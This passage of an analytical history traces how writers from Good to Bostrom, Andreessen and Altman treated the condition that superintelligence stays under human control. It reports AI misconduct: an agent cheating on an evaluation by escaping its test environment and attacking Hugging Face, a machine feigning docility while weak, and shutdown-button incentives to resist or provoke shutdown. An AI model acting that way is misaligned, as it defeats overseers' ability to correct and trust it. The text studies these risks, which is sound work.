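Bostrom's views on control changed more gradually than Yudkowsky's. In the 1998 debate, he treated a superintelligence with the wrong values as a rare mistake. Five years later, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he repeated the idea that superintelligence may be the last invention people need to make, and attached no condition to it. But two pages later he wrote that our "entire future may hinge" on how people choose its first motivations.

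Bostrom wanted the machine's top goal to be friendliness towards all humans and probably many other creatures. He argued that such a machine would stay friendly, since a true friend does not try to become someone who wants to hurt you. The machine could also help work out what people really meant by their requests. Good had suggested in 1982 that people might build the machine first and then ask it about ethics, but Bostrom wanted it to be friendly before anyone asked.

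Things could go wrong if the creators made the machine serve only themselves, or if well-meaning programmers made a big mistake. His example was a machine whose goal is to make paperclips, and which turns the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories.

Yet he ended by favouring superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". His reason was the order in which dangerous technologies arrive. Let *s* be the chance that superintelligence destroys humanity and *n* the chance that advanced nanotechnology does. If superintelligence comes first and then removes the danger from nanotechnology, the chance of survival is

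1 − *s*

If nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive both:

(1 − *n*)(1 − *s*)

The first is always larger if *s* is the same in both cases. But the extra time might lower *s*, so people would first have to compare the danger that waiting adds with the danger it removes, as den Otter proposed in 1998. Bostrom's "great care" and his "as soon as possible" are in tension, and he did not say how much delay the care would justify.

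### The argument of 2012 and 2014

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, set out two claims that support most of his later case. He put them to use in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he named the difficulty "the control problem". Together, the two works argue roughly as follows:

1. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom called this the orthogonality thesis.
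2. So a superintelligence need not care about people, and one that only calculates digits of pi is probably easier to build than one that does care.
3. A few means are useful for almost any goal: staying in existence, keeping the goal, thinking better, having better technology and having more resources. This is the instrumental convergence thesis.
4. People are made of useful resources and might interfere, so a superintelligence with most goals would have a reason to get rid of them.
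5. The first superintelligence might be too powerful for anyone to correct.
6. So people need to solve the control problem before it exists.

In the third step, Bostrom developed Omohundro's argument but avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He pointed out that people have good reasons to file their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to. He was also more cautious than Omohundro about how rational a machine would become, since an agent has little reason to remove its inconsistencies if it never meets anyone who could exploit them.

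Giving a machine a modest goal does not necessarily limit the resources it acquires. A machine with the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that there are 32. It would stop only if its goals penalized further checking in some way.

These claims also answer Vinge's idea that superhuman minds are unknowable. In 1998 Bostrom thought people could predict a superintelligence's behavior by finding out what its makers valued. By 2012 he thought they could predict some of its behavior even without knowing its goals, because many goals share the same means. They could expect it to want resources, even though they could not foresee its exact methods.

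The paper also weakens a hope from the 1998 debate, that a superintelligence would behave well because it needed human cooperation. Bostrom agreed that a machine calculating pi might cooperate while that was the best way to get more digits, but argued that its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn" once it expected to get more by destroying humanity. This is a serious problem for Good's condition, because a machine that is docile only while it is weak would look the same as one that is really docile.

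In the 2014 book, Bostrom sorted the possible remedies into two groups. Capability control limits what a machine can do, for example by confining it or by shutting it down automatically when it shows signs of danger. Motivation selection shapes its goals. He considered capability control a temporary aid at best, so safety would depend mostly on motivation selection. He still wanted superintelligence to arrive before nanotechnology, but he now also argued that if superintelligence arrived later, there would be more time to solve the control problem.

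The book opens with a fable about sparrows who decide to raise an owl as a helper. One of them suggests learning to tame owls first, but most of the flock flies off to look for an egg. The few who stay behind find it hard to study taming without an owl to practise on. The fable illustrates a real difficulty with step 6, since methods people develop before a machine exists may not suit the one they eventually get.

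### Would a superintelligence be good anyway?

An objection to the first step is that intelligence might bring good values with it. Yudkowsky believed something like this in 1998. As Chalmers explained, Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If Kant was right and intelligence goes with rationality, an intelligence explosion would also bring a "morality explosion". David Hume held that a perfectly rational being could still want anything at all. Chalmers leaned towards Hume but was not certain.

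Bostrom replied that his thesis does not depend on Hume. By "intelligence" he meant skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan brilliantly. Likewise, even if there are moral truths that move everyone who fully understands them, a machine might plan brilliantly without being able to understand them fully.

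This reply refutes the claim that a dangerous superintelligence is impossible, but it does not show that one is likely. Bostrom acknowledged that his thesis concerns which minds are possible, not how easy it would be to build each kind. The rest of his case therefore depends on step 2, and he gave much less support for the view that simple, inhuman goals are easier to build. A machine that learns from people might pick up many of their values, but that possibility is a weak reason to skip work on control when a failure could be permanent.

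*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, separated the safety of machines approaching human intelligence from the problem of making more intelligent ones use their abilities "for good rather than ill". By then, an academic handbook could present the second problem as one of several topics in ethics. Anyone writing optimistically about superintelligence after 2014 had a well-known argument to answer.

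### Andreessen's manifesto

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen didn't answer the academic work on control. He expected an "intelligence takeoff" and declared a belief in accelerationism, which he defined as the "conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". Unlike most of the earlier authors, he called himself both a "techno-optimist" and an "accelerationist".

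He mentioned control mainly to say that people have it. "All the machines work for us", he wrote, and people will always be "the masters of technology, not mastered by technology". This assumes that Good's condition will be met. His examples of machines serving people come from the past, when machines had no plans of their own, so they don't address Omohundro's argument about machines that have them.

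Andreessen also argued that slowing AI would lead to deaths, and he called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Delay may well have that effect, as Kurzweil had argued against Joy. But if a superintelligence might also kill people, those lives count too, and Andreessen left them out of the comparison.

According to Fortune (2023), he named trust and safety measures and tech ethics among the enemies of techno-optimism. That goes beyond assuming that control will take care of itself, because some of the people he opposed were working on control. He did say that he expected neither utopia nor apocalypse, and he trusted markets to discipline those who sell bad products. Like Kurzweil's similar argument, his argument about markets works best for mistakes that people can survive and learn from.

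### Altman and OpenAI

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is at least as optimistic about what superintelligence could do. In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he announced that "the takeoff has started" and described a future of abundant energy and intelligence. But he proposed that we first "solve the alignment problem", so that people can "robustly guarantee" that AI systems pursue what humanity really wants in the long term, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available.

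This keeps the condition but treats it as work to be done. It is closer to Wiener's demand for "the purpose which we really desire" than to docility, and it does not rely on the machine to tell people how to control it. However, Altman placed alignment before *spreading* superintelligence, and not clearly before *building* it. Jackson, in *Sam Altman Reveals How Superintelligence Will Transform the 2030s*, found it unclear whether Altman thought the safety problems had to be solved before anyone pushed ahead. Altman's essay also does not say what developers should do if alignment takes longer than expected.

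People worried about control criticized its tone. The blogger thezvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thanked Altman for writing it but complained that it tries to convince readers that everything will be fine when, by default, it won't. Altman's example of a misaligned system is the social media feed, which exploits people's short-term preferences. This is a good example of a system with the wrong goal, but it is mild compared with the possibilities Bostrom discussed.

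In July 2026 Altman said in a podcast interview that "we are now, like, in the singularity" and that it would be "hugely positive". *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) does not quote him attaching any condition to this. A week earlier, an agent running on two OpenAI models had tried to cheat on an internal evaluation by breaking out of its test environment, reaching the internet and attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

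An analyst told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this was not the Singularity, because the AI had not set its own goals and OpenAI had been able to shut it down. The shutdown is reassuring, but the lack of self-set goals is much less so, since Omohundro's chess robot does not set its own goals either. Omohundro had predicted that a capable system would treat barriers as problems to solve in pursuing whatever task people gave it, as this agent did.

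Four months later, on 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made control central to a public statement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It states the company's "core belief" that AI should empower people and leave them in control, and gives this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

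This is stricter than Good's condition, which put no limit on the machine's ability. Limiting the machine may mean giving up part of Good's promise, because a machine with a limited lead over people may leave them some inventing to do. It also raises the old problem of competition, since Moravec and Vinge both thought that rivals would ignore any such limit. OpenAI presents its statement as a starting point for shared safety standards, and a limit would have to be shared to work. In The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, Altman tells employees about three proposals that the industry has discussed, including a more drastic one in which a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. That might end the race, but it would leave everybody dependent on the winner's goodwill.

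Some optimists have restored the controllability condition. Altman states it in both his 2025 essay and the 2026 statement, and Kurzweil had come to support alignment research by 2024, but Andreessen still assumes that the machines will serve us. Altman's position matters more in practice because his company is building the systems he writes about. It is also harder to judge from his writing alone, since a company can publish a condition and keep building before anyone has met it.

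## Why some writers kept the condition and others did not

Singularity writers did not simply forget about control as the years passed. The table sorts the main cases by what each author argued, regardless of how he quoted Good.

| Treatment of Good's condition | 1959 to 1992 | 1993 to 2000 | 2001 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps it as work to be done | Good (1959, 1965, 1970), Minsky (1984), Drexler (1986) | Chislenko (1998) | Yudkowsky (2001), Bostrom (2003, 2014), Omohundro (2007), Chalmers (2010), Kurzweil (2024), Altman (2025) |
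| Leaves it out | Kurzweil (1990) | More (1996, 1998), Hanson (1998) | Singularity University (2009) |
| Assumes that it will be met | Solomonoff (1985) | Bostrom (1998), Sandberg (1998) | Kurzweil (2005, in part), Andreessen (2023) |
| Argues that it cannot be met | None | Vinge (1993), Good (1998) | Kurzweil (2005, in part) |
| Argues that it need not be met | Moravec (1988) | Yudkowsky (1998), Nielsen (1998), Kurzweil (1999) | None |

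Joy and the 2009 AAAI panel don't fit this pattern. Joy wanted people to stop some of the research altogether, and the panel doubted that anyone would build an ultraintelligent machine.

The table is useful for following individual writers, but it is a poor basis for counting because it contains only well-known texts and its last column draws heavily on academic work about control. Good, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Kurzweil each appear in more than one row. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Kurzweil all came to treat control as work to be done, while Good began with that view and ended up thinking that nobody could prevent a takeover. An explanation has to account for these changes of mind as well as for differences between authors, so temperament alone is not enough.

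### A trend, or a future nobody can know

The condition may have been lost when "Singularity" came to mean accelerating change in general, since a trend has no first machine to make docile. This explanation fits Singularity University well, and part of Kurzweil's 2005 book. It does not fit Bostrom or Yudkowsky in 1998, because both were writing about a superhuman machine and neither treated control over it as a problem to be solved first. Kurzweil had also already left control out in 1990, fifteen years before that book.

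The trend may have mattered more because it made the outcome look settled. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of *More Everything Forever*, Becker (2025) argues that Kurzweil's long curve of progress is mostly an effect of perspective. People remember recent events in more detail than distant ones, so a list of milestones gets denser towards the present whatever happened. Becker points out that Kurzweil's list omits gunpowder, the railway and the germ theory of disease, none of which fits the curve.

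Moore's law is a real exponential trend, but Becker cites economists who found that it did not sustain itself. The number of transistors on a chip grew about two-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, and keeping up that pace took eighteen times as much spending and staff in 2014 as in 1971. So the trend continued because companies kept choosing to pay for it. They can also choose to pay for work on control, which a reader of Kurzweil's curves might easily overlook.

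The suggestion that authors stopped asking about control because they thought the future was unknowable explains few of the authors in the table. Those who set control aside were usually confident about the future, and Moravec and Kurzweil described it in detail. Vinge did use unknowability as an excuse not to speculate. Becker reports that when people pressed him about life after the Singularity, he would reply, "Why do you think I called it the Singularity?" But Vinge also wrote more about control than most of the optimists did, and Becker notes that the futurists who took up his idea largely did not share his reluctance to speculate. Unknowability may still have discouraged some readers from thinking about control.

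### Competition

Vinge and Good gave competition as their main reason for thinking that people could not keep control, and Moravec gave it as one of his reasons for pressing ahead.

The argument is older than any of those texts. *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes a 1966 passage in which a writer named Cade described a dilemma for any government that owned a superhuman machine. If the government restricted the machine's information, it would get worse advice; otherwise, it would in effect surrender the country to the machine's judgement. Cade thought that a nation led by such a machine would quickly dominate the world, so somebody was bound to build one, and other nations would have to hand over control as well or be dominated.

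In Cade's story the winning nation grows stronger, but its people no longer govern it. Moravec's space colonies win in the same sense, by expanding faster as they get rid of their human members. Anyone who cares more about the people than about the nation or colony has no reason to want such a victory. It might happen anyway if each step towards it looks like an advantage at the time.

Competition explains why so few authors proposed stopping, but it is a much weaker explanation for why anyone would neglect control, since a race is a good reason to have a method of control ready early. Drexler and Chalmers both took competition seriously and still proposed safeguards. Competition doesn't explain at all why Kurzweil neglected control in 1990, when he worried about human self-esteem, or why Hanson did in 1998, when he was interested in the speed of growth.

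### Welcoming the machines

Some authors thought control unnecessary because they were happy for machines to replace people or merge with them. This explains most of the last row of the table, and the evidence is unusually good because Moravec, Kurzweil and the young Yudkowsky all gave this reason themselves. Nielsen, the exception, hoped that machines and people would want different things.

But welcoming a posthuman future did not always lead writers to neglect control. In 1998 Bostrom helped found the World Transhumanist Association, which wanted to overcome ageing, the limits of human intelligence and confinement to Earth. He later made the control problem famous. Anyone who hopes to become posthuman must first survive the arrival of superintelligence, so that hope can be a reason to take more care. Andreessen, by contrast, set control aside but did not welcome the replacement of humans.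 He insisted that people would remain the masters of technology.

A related belief is that a sufficiently intelligent machine will also be good. According to Burden and colleagues, Bostrom meant his orthogonality thesis to counter this belief. This suggests that some people held the belief, but among the writers in the table only Yudkowsky clearly defended it at length.

His case is the closest here to an experiment, because one person both gave up the premise and reversed his conclusion. But he started work on Friendly AI before he had fully given up the premise, so losing it cannot fully explain the reversal.

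### Readers and funders

Authors may have left out the danger because hope paid better. There certainly was a market for hope. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, studied the influence of Moravec and Kurzweil as a scholar of religion, and collected evidence about who was listening:

- In his survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30% had read at least one book by Moravec, Kurzweil or a similar author. A robotics website helped to promote the survey, so keen readers may have been likelier to answer.
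- More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on Singularity University's first graduate programme.
- Congress invited Kurzweil to speak in favour of a bill to fund nanotechnology, which became law in December 2003.

Warnings about danger also attracted attention. According to Geraci, worries about hyperintelligent machines came up in the debate on that bill, and Congress wrote them into the final text. Joy's warning was a magazine cover story. Bill Gates praised Kurzweil as the best predictor of AI's future but also endorsed Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which became a surprise bestseller. Novelists had an obvious reason to prefer danger, since they need something to go wrong. Geraci notes that in Charles Stross's fiction, the machines after the Singularity are selfish and domineering, and some use uploaded human minds as currency.

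Demand for optimistic messages explains what institutions published better than it explains what authors believed. A school that sells courses to executives has little reason to advertise the risk of extinction. But none of this evidence shows that an author cut a warning to please a publisher or donor, and Kurzweil gave a quite different reason for leaving engineered diseases out of his 1990 book.

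### Distance

People also worry less about things that seem far away, and human-level machine intelligence seemed far away to many experts outside the movement. Most contributors to a 2008 special report on the Singularity in *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of a large engineering society, accepted that a computer could in principle equal the brain, but Geraci found that they almost uniformly thought this was centuries off. The AAAI panel had a similar attitude a year later.

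A belief that the machine was far off is a poor explanation for why the optimists dropped the condition, since most of them expected it within their own lifetimes or their children's. When Yudkowsky most firmly opposed controlling the Singularity, he hoped it would arrive in 2005. Good also thought the machine was close, but he kept the condition. Becker notes that in 1962 Good expected it by 1978, at a cost of around $500 million, which he called "cheap at the price". The clearest case of an optimist relying on the machine being far off is Kurzweil's 1990 remark that people would have time to adjust.

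Some writers may have recently restored the condition partly because superintelligence seemed closer. Altman wrote about alignment while running a company that was trying to build it, and Kurzweil discussed alignment research after chatbots had become familiar. But Andreessen wrote his manifesto in the same years and still assumed that the machines would serve us.

### A secular apocalypse

Geraci (2008) gives a religious explanation for the optimism in *Apocalyptic AI*. He identifies three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought: alienation from the present world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of humans into purified bodies that can live in it. He finds all three in popular books about AI. Moravec and Kurzweil resent the limits of the body, look forward to a world of machine intelligence, and expect people to enter it by uploading their minds.

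If this is right, it would explain why the good outcome seemed to need no condition. In the ancient texts, God has already decided that the righteous will be saved. Geraci says that writers such as Moravec and the AI researcher Hugo de Garis similarly present the coming transition as inevitable and morally good. Someone who believes in such a plan has no reason to ask whether the machine will be docile.

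The parallels are real, but they do not show that religion made these authors optimistic. Geraci compares the United States with Japan, where Shinto and Buddhist ideas have helped people welcome robots into ordinary life. This comparison supports his claim that religion affects how a culture receives technology, but it does not show whether Japanese authors were more likely to treat control as a problem, which we would need to know here.

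Apocalypses also involve a great deal of destruction. A writer who expects AI to kill everyone fits the religious pattern about as well as one who expects it to raise the dead, so the pattern does not explain why one kept the condition and the other did not. Geraci includes Minsky among the movement's supporters, and Minsky had warned in 1984 about machines that put their own goals first.

Critics have nevertheless kept comparing belief in the Singularity to religion. Burden and colleagues report that the astronomer Martin Rees compared it to belief in the Rapture. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, quotes Geraci and treats today's techno-utopians as successors to Moravec and Kurzweil. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, prefers a comparison to the Renaissance alchemists, who also promised endless wealth and life to powerful patrons.

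### Who is supposed to steer

Grouping the authors by their political ideas separates them better. In *Staring into the Singularity and Other Posthuman Tales*, Taillandier (2021) studied mainly American writing since the 1960s on cryonics, nanotechnology and artificial superintelligence. She distinguishes Promethean, spontaneous and scalar versions of the posthuman future, and connects them with three liberal ideas about what moves history: the unlimited freedom of the individual, the market's power to organise knowledge, and the rational adding-up of everyone's interests over the long term.

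Taillandier writes about liberalism rather than Good's condition, but her three ideas suggest different attitudes to the condition. If free individuals are supposed to make the future, control mostly means control over one's own body and mind. More treated risk this way in *The Extropian Principles*, and den Otter wanted something close to this for himself. If markets are supposed to make the future, nobody needs to control the machines, because buyers will reject bad ones. Moravec wrote that "antisocial software would sell poorly", and Kurzweil and Andreessen relied on markets similarly.

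A writer who adds up interests over the long term, however, counts extinction as the loss of everyone who might have lived later as well as everyone alive now, so even a small chance of losing control matters enormously. Bostrom's later work relies partly on this reasoning.

This explains how people who agreed about the technology could disagree about control. It is a weaker explanation of Moravec's larger argument, in which evolution mostly determines the direction of change and neither individuals nor markets can stop it.

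### Better tools for the question

Burden and colleagues describe the history mainly as a change of method. Before about 2000, writing on the subject was almost entirely speculative. Researchers then began to model AI systems as rational agents that maximise expected value, which let them describe more exactly what could go wrong. After 2014, Bostrom's book and the success of deep learning attracted money and talent, and much of the work became experimental.

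What happened to docility is a good example. Good left the word undefined. Burden and colleagues describe later work by Soares and others on a machine that has a shutdown button and acts to get as much value as it can. The designers have to decide how much the machine should value being shut down:

- If they set the value too low, it will resist.
- If they set it too high, it will behave badly on purpose so that people press the button.
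- If they try to make it indifferent, it will take large risks and force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

The difficulty arises for a machine that maximises value in this way, so it does not prove that nobody can build a docile machine. But it gives researchers a specific problem to work on, whereas Good offered only a condition.

Better tools help explain why control became an academic subject when it did, but not why Good, Wiener and Minsky saw the problem without them, or why the optimists of the 1990s did not take up what those three had already written. A history of AI safety research also naturally focuses on the people who went into the field, so it gives less coverage to those who read the same arguments and were not persuaded.

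### What optimists and safety advocates share

The sharpest critics think the division over control hides a more important agreement. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents their joint paper as an explanation of how artificial general intelligence (AGI) became a dominant goal in AI.

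Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises Gebru and Torres's argument. They trace the TESCREAL ideologies to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that visions of an AGI utopia and an AGI apocalypse are "two sides of the same coin". They also accuse companies of using talk of extinction to present themselves as safety organisations while building unsafe products. Torres had already argued in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that "doomers" and "accelerationists" both regard advanced technology as the way to a vastly better world.

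Good put the promise of an ultraintelligent machine in the same sentence as the condition that we can keep it under control. A writer can keep the condition because he wants the promise, as Yudkowsky did in 2001 and Altman did in 2025.

Gebru and Torres also raise an objection that none of the five treatments covers. They say that engineers can test a system only if they know what it is for, so a machine meant to do everything cannot be made safe. Good's machine is general by definition. They see that generality as the source of the problem and think people should build systems with a limited purpose instead. This is a serious practical point, but it leaves open what to do if somebody builds the general machine anyway.

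The link with eugenics is less helpful here, because if both camps inherited the same ideas from the same people, that inheritance cannot explain why they disagree about control.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions, such as that human minds are not unique and that AI will help to determine the future. But Brennan points out that Republicans and Democrats also share a belief in elections, and nobody would call them a single party. Brennan mainly objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding them all, whereas plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

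Brennan is right that many people could favour work on control without wanting to live for ever or settle other galaxies, as Wiener's example of the war game shows. But Torres is also right that several leading advocates of control did want such things, and that this affected what they tried to do. The Singularity Institute, for example, spent its early years planning to build a superintelligence.

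Becker connects the shared promise with politics through Isaac Asimov's 1950 story "The Evitable Conflict", in which people use a machine brain to design a more complicated one and repeat the process ten times. The resulting Machines run the world economy. Nobody can inspect them any longer, but they are kind because they obey a law against harming humans. Becker thinks the Singularity is attractive for the same reason, since one clever piece of programming would settle every hard question in politics and economics.

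In that story the condition is met and people still lose the power to govern themselves, so even a safe machine might not give people everything they care about. As a general account of singularity writing, the story fits Altman's hopes better than Moravec's, because Moravec offered people little more than a comfortable retirement.

### One community or several

Whether these writers formed a single movement that split over control depends partly on what counts as a movement. They knew one another. Minsky contributed two essays to the anthology Good edited in 1962, and later mentored Kurzweil, then a student at MIT. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued on the Extropians' mailing list, and Kurzweil quoted More's principles in *The Singularity Is Near*.

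They also met in the same places, from NASA's symposium in 1993 to the Singularity Summits. Richard Jones describes a 2005 Foresight Institute weekend in *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*. He had gone to argue that nanotechnology should imitate biology, and he met Drexler and J. Storrs Hall, who would speak at the 2007 Summit. The other attendees included amateur enthusiasts, internet millionaires, senior people from the defence industry and "the odd congressman". Most of the people there seemed to expect material abundance and the end of old age fairly soon.

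The members of this community never agreed about control, though, so their later disagreement does not look like a split. Minsky, Drexler and Moravec disagreed in the 1980s, before the Extropians had a mailing list. The thirteen comments of 1998 fall under four of the five treatments, and Vinge, whose ideas they were discussing, had argued for the fifth. Several important authors were also hardly part of the community. Good was invited to comment in 1998 but did not. When Geraci visited Moravec's old department, the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon, many people there said they had never discussed Moravec's claims before.

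Singularity writers formed one community, at least from the early 1990s until about 2012, but they never agreed about control. The split in 2012 was between institutions, and it came when the Singularity Institute sold its conference and its name.

Some of the same people paid both for building advanced AI and for warning about it, which weakens the idea that funders rewarded only optimism. Peter Thiel helped start the Singularity Summit and later joined Altman and Elon Musk in founding OpenAI. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in the AI company DeepMind, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.
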